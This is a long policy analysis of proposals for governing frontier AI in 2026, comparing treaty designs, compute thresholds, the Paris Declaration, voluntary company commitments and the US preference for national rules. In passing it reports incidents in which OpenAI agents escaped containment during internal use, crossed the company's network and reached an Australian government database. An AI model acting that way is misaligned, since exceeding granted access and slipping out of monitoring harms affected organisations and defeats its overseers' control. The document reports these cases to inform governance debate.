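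The absence of the United States and China matters more, because their companies train most frontier models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the US government sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. The signatories have some leverage, because the EU can set conditions for access to its market and the Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML. But the Call does not mention using it.

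Carney has gone a little further by proposing a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators without a treaty, and its members put its standards into their own law. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN. But he wrote in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) that the situation is urgent enough to require practical solutions.

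In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year and said that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The timetable is tight because the UN's Global Dialogue has only one session left and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor would have to finish the work.

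### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Call leaves the content of the rules open. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) had already proposed some in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, under what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers above a set threshold of training compute would need to pass audits of their models, information security and governance, while those below it could carry on as before. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

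A model audit uses evaluations and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A security audit checks whether outsiders could steal the weights, source code or training data. A governance audit examines how the company assesses risks and plans for emergencies, and whether its staff take safety seriously. Scholefield and colleagues take this last idea from the nuclear industry, where visitors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) review a plant's documents and interview its employees.

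Each audit can catch failures that the others miss. In the Hugging Face case, an audit just before release would have come too late. A security audit might have shown how easily an agent could cross OpenAI's network, and a governance audit might have examined who was monitoring the agent. The conditional treaty would cover cases like this because it regulates development, but the Call's request for "pre-deployment" testing might not.

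Scholefield and colleagues based their treaty on a review of proposals published since 2023 and found considerable agreement on the outline. Most proposals use training compute as a first filter. Many would make a developer's permission to continue depend on evaluation results, and many add security requirements. The proposals would also revise the compute threshold as training methods improve, but they differ on where to set it.

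| Proposal or law | Type | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Proposed treaty | 10²¹ |
| Bilge | Proposed treaty | 10²³ |
| Trager and colleagues | Proposed certification of states | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | Proposed treaty | 10²⁵ |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ |
| US executive order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ |

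The highest compute threshold in the four international proposals is 10,000 times the lowest. Sixteen H100 chips would reach the lowest in less than a day and the highest in about twenty years. Domestic lawmakers have chosen higher thresholds than most treaty drafters, probably because they have to answer to the companies that would handle the required paperwork.

A more important disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. Righetti therefore wants tests that would convince a sceptical public, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. A model that can only answer biology questions may not be dangerous at all. Miotti and Wasil put the burden on developers, who would have to provide positive evidence of safety,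 as companies do in other high-risk industries.

Whether developers must prove that a model is safe or governments must prove that it is dangerous decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is at present. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter an evaluation's result, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous scenario. Britain's AI Security Institute says that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If developers bear the burden of proof, an honest auditor might therefore have to refuse every model above the threshold, which would turn the conditional treaty into a halt. If governments bear it, the audits may rarely stop anything.

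Miotti and Wasil accept that full proof of safety is impossible today, and suggest that broader risk assessments might be enough. A developer could organise these as a safety case, a structured argument in which it sets out the hazards, evidence and safeguards, and tries to show that the risk stays below a limit set by the regulator. This seems the most workable middle position, but the proposals disagree on how to set the limit.

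### Four models for the institution

People who propose an international body often borrow from an existing one. The table compares four designs with the network of institutes in the conditional treaty.

| Design | Who sets standards | Who inspects | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | The treaty and the agency | The agency's own inspectors | Report to the UN Security Council |
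| Certification of states, as in civil aviation | The international body | National regulators inspect companies; the body audits the regulators | Other states restrict trade or access |
| Scientific panel | Nobody; the panel gives evidence | Nobody | None |
| Joint laboratory | The member states | The members inspect the laboratory; outsiders need a separate inspectorate | A ban on rival projects, which states must enforce |
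| Network of safety institutes | The treaty and the institutes | Mostly the institute of the developer's own country | A pause in development |

One model for an international AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It began work in 1957 to promote and safeguard the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 enlarged its role. Its inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. AI resembles nuclear technology in one useful respect, since advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce physical goods that inspectors can count.

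The comparison with the IAEA supports binding safety rules less than it seems to. The IAEA's compulsory inspections check what happens to nuclear material. They do not establish whether a reactor is safe, which national regulators decide. The agency's safety standards are mostly advice to those regulators, and its safety teams visit by invitation. An international body enforcing AI safety rules would therefore have to make compulsory the kind of safety work that the IAEA mostly does on request.

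An international body for AI would also need an agreed measure of danger. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb, but AI has no comparable figure. A thief can also copy a model's weights, which is impossible with uranium.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's membership rules would also suit AI badly. The treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. If AI followed that pattern, the United States and China would exempt the companies most in need of inspection. Arms inspectors elsewhere have had mixed success even with legal access, so a right to inspect would not guarantee effective inspections.

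**Certification on the model of civil aviation.** National authorities inspect airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits those authorities. ICAO has little power to punish a state with weak oversight, but other states can keep that state's airlines out. The United States and the EU both restrict airlines on this basis.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for AI in 2023. An International AI Organisation would set standards and certify states. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The advantages are that governments keep their own regulators and foreign inspectors do not need to see a company's secrets. The trade restrictions also work without the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

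By the time ICAO began auditing states in the 1990s, aviation standards were based on extensive engineering knowledge and a long record of crash investigations. AI has neither, so a certificate might mean only that a regulator had carried out unreliable tests in the approved way. The sanction of exclusion from a common market would also hurt the United States and China, the states that matter most, far less than a small exporter, because they have large markets at home.

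A second gap is that a dangerous model can do damage in a country that never imported it, whereas a country can keep out an unsafe airliner by refusing to let it land. Trager and colleagues also limited their scheme to civilian AI, just as ICAO's founding convention does not cover military aircraft, so a government could follow every rule and still train a dangerous model for its army.

Scientific panels such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarise what researchers know. Scholefield and colleagues cite work that treats shared scientific understanding as a precondition for past progress on climate and biodiversity. The Call's institution would lack a credible way to say that models have crossed a capability threshold and that states should meet. A scientific panel on AI could provide one.

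Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but much of the evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that trained it. A panel without a right to that evidence depends on what companies choose to share. Timing is another difficulty. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. The UN's AI panel does better by reporting every year, but several generations of models now appear in that time.

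Some proposals would let only an international laboratory train the most powerful models. Bilge's draft treaty reserves models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and bans any above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil suggest a Multinational AGI Consortium for models above 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Cass-Beggs and colleagues prefer to define the limits by risk. A joint laboratory would take over when the risk stops being tolerable, and nobody could proceed when it becomes unacceptable.

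The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent for an international AI body than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which is the usual comparison. CERN shows that governments can pay for expensive machines together and share the results, but it publishes its work, does no military research, and did not require any member to give up a profitable industry. In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would keep its bombs until the system was running. A country with a lead in AI today could make a similar offer and also be refused.

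A joint laboratory would end the race among its members, at least for the largest models. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody else was training above the limit. The laboratory would also put the most dangerous models in one place, where a single theft or bad decision could do enormous harm.

The conditional treaty's network of institutes is probably easier to build than any of these except the panel. Governments agreed to create such a network at the Seoul summit in 2024, to share information about models' capabilities and risks and to monitor incidents, according to the UK government. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The treaty would add the power to pause a company, which governments would find hardest to hand over. The deepest tests require security clearance and access to model weights, so the institute in a developer's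 own country may be the only one able to run them. In that case, other states would have to trust, for example, an American institute to stop an American company.

### Ageing thresholds, capture and delay

A treaty that sets a threshold in FLOP starts to go out of date as soon as states sign it, because training methods keep improving. If the threshold were reviewed yearly, it could become outdated by a factor of between 3 and 60 between reviews, based on estimates of progress that also worry the designers of a halt. Reviews every two months would reduce that to a factor of between 1.2 and 2.

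Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute used after the main training run or while a model is answering. A rule that ignores both will miss some of the gains in capability. Thresholds based on other measures also have problems. Developers can count parameters, but there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. PauseAI's threshold also covers models that their developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. In 2023 that meant frontier models, but it now covers cheap models too.

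Supporters reply that states can let a technical body make revisions, and there are good precedents. The EU's AI Act and the American executive order both let officials update their thresholds. Aviation shows how this can work between states. ICAO's council adopts a new standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that cannot comply must notify the others. This answers most of the objection about numbers if governments accept being bound by changes they did not individually approve, which the major powers might not do for AI.

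Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to prevent. Developers know their models best, and some claim this makes them the best evaluators because they know how to prompt a model to show its full ability. But they also have an interest in finding nothing wrong. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in July 2026, and that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States. The proposals may be sincere, but adopting them would give the largest companies strong influence over the design of their own inspector, and other countries would have reason to worry about whose interests it served.

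One remedy is to divide testing between private and public auditors. In a proposal cited by Scholefield and colleagues, accredited private auditors would run routine tests that require only an ordinary user's access. Public auditors with security clearance would handle the critical risks, including tests that require access to a model's inner workings. This reduces companies' influence over the most important tests. It does little to stop a government from favoring its national champion, so the treaty would also need some foreign inspectors or a right to repeat the tests. Smaller firms fear that expensive audits will protect incumbents. A high compute threshold would exempt most of these firms, but it would also leave more risks unchecked.

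The most serious objection to binding international rules is that they take too long to set up. Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened three and a half years later. Governments signed the UN's climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions targets took effect only in 2005. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, rules delayed that long may cover technology that is no longer in use.

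One reply is to split the negotiation, so that a framework convention states the goals and creates the institution, and later protocols set the detailed duties. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, recommend this for AI, but with the protocols listed at the start and a timetable for each. They would also settle verification arrangements at the outset and offer members market access and a share of the benefits. This would avoid some of the delay of the climate talks, although a timetable helps little if a major power refuses to negotiate.

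Another reply is to develop technical standards before a treaty is agreed. Kristina Fort suggests that safety institutes write these standards, since the institutes can move faster than the established international standards bodies, even if some states see them as less legitimate. A treaty could then adopt standards already in use. Other researchers in the review conclude that governments should concentrate on this kind of technical work, because competition between states makes a binding treaty unrealistic in the near term.

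## The case for standards agreed first by willing governments and companies

Governments and companies that already agree on a standard can adopt it now and leave the treaty until others are ready. France took this route with the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, and Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Such standards are soft law, which nobody can enforce, so much depends on whether companies keep their promises. Their record so far is not very encouraging, though it is better than a pessimist might expect.

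### Why start with soft law

The simplest argument is that willing governments and companies can agree on standards quickly. The Paris Declaration came less than seven weeks after the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI, and it did not need to be ratified.

Soft law can also include companies directly. A treaty binds states, which must then pass laws to bind the companies on their territory. In Paris, company heads signed the same text as presidents and prime ministers. Only a developer can carry out some of the promises, such as keeping a way to shut down a model during training.

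A declaration is also easier to update than a treaty. If a testing method written into a treaty goes out of date, states may have to amend the treaty, while the signatories of a declaration can agree on a better method. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal and can work across countries with different legal systems.

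Supporters also expect voluntary standards to become binding law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that if one company has made a specific promise, its rivals will find it difficult to argue that the promise is impractical. Legislators can then make it compulsory with less fear of demanding the impossible.

The AI summits followed roughly this pattern. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Bletchley summit began a step-by-step process of building consensus. Six months later, companies at the Seoul summit promised to write safety frameworks inspired by those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. China joined the consensus at Bletchley, stayed out of the Seoul declaration and signed again in Paris in 2025. Countries can easily rejoin a process this loose, but they can also easily leave it.

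### What the Paris Declaration promises

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and about 50 people took part in Paris or by video. The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, accepting responsibility according to their roles, and sharing information about incidents to give others early warning.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has separate promises for governments and developers, and the wording varies a good deal in strength.

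| Who promises | What | Key wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | "agree to publish", if "non-sensitive" | Fairly firm |
| Everyone | Follow safety standards | "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on the standards |
| Everyone | Improve incident reporting | "recognize the value" | Weak |
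| Governments | Give whistleblowers secure channels | "commit to offer" | Firm |
| Governments | Clarify responsibility for large-scale damage | "recognize the need" | Weak |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | "commit to disclose" | Firm |
| Developers | Support independent evaluation | "where appropriate", "as appropriate" | Weak |
| Developers | Keep a way to shut models down | "commit to implement", for operations "within their control" | Firm |
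| Developers | Deal with the removal of safeguards from models | "acknowledge the risk" | Weak |

The hedging matters most for outside evaluation, where a version of "appropriate" appears twice in one promise. The text does not name anyone to decide what is appropriate, so presumably the developer decides. It also ties evaluation to "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms might not have to change anything.

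The promise of "strict compliance" is weaker than it sounds, because it adds something only where an authority recognises a standard without making it law. If a country has made a standard compulsory, companies there must comply anyway, and if it has no standard, they have nothing to comply with.

The shutdown promise is probably the most useful. It covers training and internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped and many other rules do not apply. But the phrase "within their control" excludes copies of open-weight models, and perhaps an agent that has already moved to somebody else's computer. A shutdown mechanism also helps only once somebody notices the problem, which took OpenAI days. The weak wording on incident reporting is therefore a serious gap. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", although all four of the Security Council's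 expert speakers had asked for better reporting.

The declaration sets no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no procedure for checking progress. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The Élysée and Dutch versions include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The difference may only be a leftover from an earlier draft.

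### Who signed, and who did not

The Canadian version lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Five of these nine had signed the Call for Control in September. France, Britain and Japan had not, so the two initiatives together have wider support than either alone. Germany, Spain and the European Commission backed the Call but are on neither Paris list.

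Ten companies signed at first: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI without explanation. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including Bengio's LawZero.

Neither the United States nor China signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google or Meta. Google's absence is a particular problem for a common evaluation framework because Google trains some of the most capable models.

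Google did sign the Dumfries House Principles a few weeks later, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted these ten principles after King Charles III invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Signatories promise AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design and that stays under human control, which is more general than the Paris text. When there are several declarations, a company can choose to sign the least demanding one.

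### A network to make tests comparable

For the technical work, the Paris signatories want to draw on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public bodies that test AI models. Following the agreement in Seoul, nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

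Much of its practical work is joint testing, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The first exercise used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Later ones covered AI agents and more languages.

The aim is more to learn why test results differ than to grade a model. Two institutes may word a question differently, allow a different number of attempts or disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer. Until they agree on these details, a government cannot tell whether a worse result in Tokyo than in London reflects a riskier model or just different testing.

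Comparable results would help countries such as Sierra Leone, which would struggle to test a frontier model alone. The network may also keep American experts involved in the technical work even though their government did not sign in Paris. But its members agree only on how to measure a risk. Others must decide how much risk is too much, and the network cannot make a company hand over a model.

### The Manchester Compact

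Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that the country's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). The G20 has one clear advantage over the Paris group because both the United States and China belong to it. Its members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) notes.

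On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
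- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The British government has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations. The target for agreement is the leaders' summit in November 2027.

Burnham conceded that the world cannot wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute had warned in a letter that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The institute was "highly uncertain" but thought that AI capabilities could exceed people's ability to control them. If so, a compact whose implementation starts after November 2027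 may come too late to govern the systems that prompted it.

The British plan borrows from Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. That is a fairly good precedent for soft law, because the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in 2009, has worked without a treaty. But the G20 acted after the banks had failed and while every large economy was suffering, and it has no comparable shared experience of AI.

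ENIKOS also calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which fits awkwardly with a forum that works by consensus. Britain may have to choose between a text weak enough for every member to accept and a stronger one that only some sign. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. On that view, a stronger text without them would have much the same gap as the Paris Declaration.

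### Agreement abroad before a law at home

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles before any dedicated British AI law, and that the government has no timetable for such a law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked in September for a comprehensive law with duties proportionate to risk. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ministers can add some requirements through a cybersecurity bill now before Parliament, but Burnham accepted that the bill would not fully cover the challenges of AI.

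There is a reasonable case for starting with standards agreed by willing governments and companies. Most frontier models come from outside Britain, and a British law passed now might clash with whatever the G20 agrees. Companies that work in many countries would also prefer one set of rules.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could regulate at least one leading developer without waiting for other countries. A working law would also give British negotiators an example to show other governments. By seeking international agreement first, Britain lets slower G20 members influence when it legislates at home.

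### How companies kept earlier promises

Wang and colleagues studied eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with sufficient evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

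The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent in one place, but 17 per cent fits the company scores it describes. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them.

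A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The high scores also need caution, because companies might have done some of these things without promising to. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many did so only because they make no models that generate either.

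Eight of the 20 companies that promised in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework had not done so by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to grade the 12 frameworks that companies had published. The criteria are drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

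Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one company had already made each of those promises, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to the industry's youth.

All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who could decide. These grades measure what companies wrote, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests. But outsiders cannot easily show that a company broke its framework if the framework commits it to little.

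Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and allow the public to check them. The Paris Declaration does fairly well on roles, since it separates governments from developers, but it is precise in only a few places. It also doesn't call for the progress report that Wang and colleagues suggest companies publish six months after signing. A report on the Paris commitments would be due in May 2027, early enough to be useful to the G20.

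The White House has moved a little in this direction with the "morally binding" commitment that American executives signed in September. Its AI task force expects companies to have safety teams and outside evaluation partners by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the commitment easier to check, but LaCasse reports that the consequences of missing them are unknown.

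### Competition, and the route into law

Companies are most likely to abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it would put them behind their rivals, and some frameworks allow for this. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose a company promises only that its model will not add much to the danger from models already available. If a rival releases something riskier, the company can follow without breaking its promise. The rival can then use the same reasoning, so the total risk rises even though both keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

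Supporters of soft law reply that it can become binding. Safety frameworks, for example, went from a voluntary practice to part of the law in about two years. A few companies began writing them in 2023, and others promised in Seoul in 2024 to do the same. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and covers models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework meeting set criteria.

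This is a success, but the Californian version has some of the same weakness as the original promises. The state enforces what a company has written in its own framework, so a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law could discourage companies from being specific. The European code is better in this respect because it sets requirements for the framework's content.

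The example also counts against Britain's choice to wait. California and the EU wrote safety frameworks into their rules without first getting the G20 to agree. If they had insisted on international agreement first, the Seoul promises would probably still be voluntary there too.

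## The case for national rules and narrow talks between rivals

The proposals described so far all seek common rules for frontier AI, in a treaty or a voluntary text. The US government rejects that aim and wants each country to make its own rules. It deals with China through talks about particular risks and a planned line for reporting AI incidents. Since American companies train many of the leading models, no global regime can achieve much while the US government holds this position. There are serious arguments for the position, although American officials have mostly made them in a sentence or two.

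### What American officials have said

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He promised to encourage the technology rather than "rein it in", but to watch it closely. He calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so American statements that use the term usually mean AI in general.

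The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued at the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI that rapid progress in AI is no reason to put it under international control, as RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports. China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

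In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had already rejected a global framework and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant that a country should secure its future by contributing to breakthroughs with other free-market economies, without trying to build every part of the technology at home. A White House official later said that Washington would press the other G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026).

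Trump returned to the subject on 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. Reports differ on the wording of his key sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) both give the phrase as "robust regulation".

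Opposing globalist regulation is different from opposing all robust regulation, because a government can do the first and still pass strict laws of its own. It's unclear from Trump's speech at the UN which position he meant, since his attack on a globalist scheme fits the first and his promise not to rein AI in fits the second.

### The case against a world regulator

The best argument for national rules is probably democratic accountability. Rules for AI affect what people may say, which jobs exist and how a country defends itself. Voters who dislike their government's choices can remove it, but they cannot remove an international body, which answers to its member governments, many of them unelected. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, for example, a network of institutes could pause an American company's work, and Americans who disagreed could not vote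 out the people who made the decision.

But AI also affects people who have no vote in the country that regulates it. When one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government database, Australians could not punish the American officials who might have required better containment. National accountability works well for a country's own citizens, but foreigners get only what their governments can obtain by diplomacy or by restricting access to their markets.

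Governments might also use a world body to restrict political speech. China's lead AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also oversees censorship of the Chinese internet, and since 2023 its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If an international agency could decide which models are safe, some members would press it to count political speech as a danger. Human rights groups had a similar worry about the UN convention on cybercrime, which Russia first proposed and the General Assembly adopted in 2024. They warned that governments could use its provisions on sharing evidence to pursue journalists and dissidents.

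Capture by companies would also do more damage at the global level. If one national regulator becomes too friendly with developers, regulators elsewhere can still reach a different conclusion, but a single world regulator would leave no others to do so.

A narrow mandate would address much of this. An agency that dealt only with biological weapons and escaped AI agents would have little reason to examine chatbots' answers about politics. But mandates tend to grow, and a sceptic may reasonably doubt that 193 governments would keep this one narrow.

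Supporters and sceptics of a halt both fear that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Supporters want rivals to stop together, but sceptics doubt that a rival would keep its word. They can point out that American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would probably expose a secret American project sooner than their Chinese counterparts could expose a Chinese one. A treaty with identical terms might therefore bind the United States more tightly.

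Each side already suspects the other of using safety concerns to gain an advantage. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

This is a strong argument against restraint by one country, but it counts against mutual restraint only to the extent that verification is doubtful. It also assumes that the winner of the race would control what it had built. If the winner might not, a lead is worth much less, and a government that fears losing control has some reason to want its rival to be careful too.

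Finally, rules adopted early can lock in mistakes if they are hard to change. A national government can reverse itself quickly, as the United States did in the summer of 2026. On 12 June it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Dozens of states could hardly have agreed to amend a treaty in a month.

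The same episode is also a warning about national rules. MacCarthy and Schonander call it a setback for stable American governance, and customers abroad lost a product overnight because of a decision they had no part in. Being able to correct a rule also does little good after an irreversible accident, so some people want rules before the evidence is complete.

Together, these arguments are a strong case against a powerful world regulator with a broad mandate, but a much weaker one against a common format for incident reports or against governments comparing their test results.

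### What this position accepts

Opponents of international control may still favour safeguards at home, and the US government has some. MacCarthy and Schonander describe an executive order that sets up a framework for companies and the government to jointly manage the risks of AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from major American developers before release. The restrictions on Fable and Mythos went further than most commitments in a voluntary declaration.

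Even Trump accepted in his Shenzhen speech that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. But IANS notes that he did not name any new law or order in the excerpts the press pool circulated.

Critics think the White House takes those dangers too lightly. Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The democratic argument, that elected governments should answer for the rules, has little force if those governments decline to write any. The case for national rules therefore depends on Congress or the executive doing a fair amount, and voluntary commitments with no penalty may not be enough.

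The American request to the G20 is also hard to reconcile with letting each country choose for itself. The United States can cite self-government as a reason not to join an oversight body, but it is less clear why that principle should stop Canada and Norway from building one.

Abroad, this position allows for partnerships between friendly countries and direct talks with China. China sees those talks as a supplement to global governance, while the United States sees them as closer to a substitute. Two days after the September agreement, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson promised to keep talking with Washington and insisted on a central role for the UN, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

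### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing result on the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not become regular.

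Anthropic gave both governments a reason to start again. On 7 April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists and criminal groups. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on an "intergovernmental dialogue", which sounds broader and does not commit either country to a protocol.

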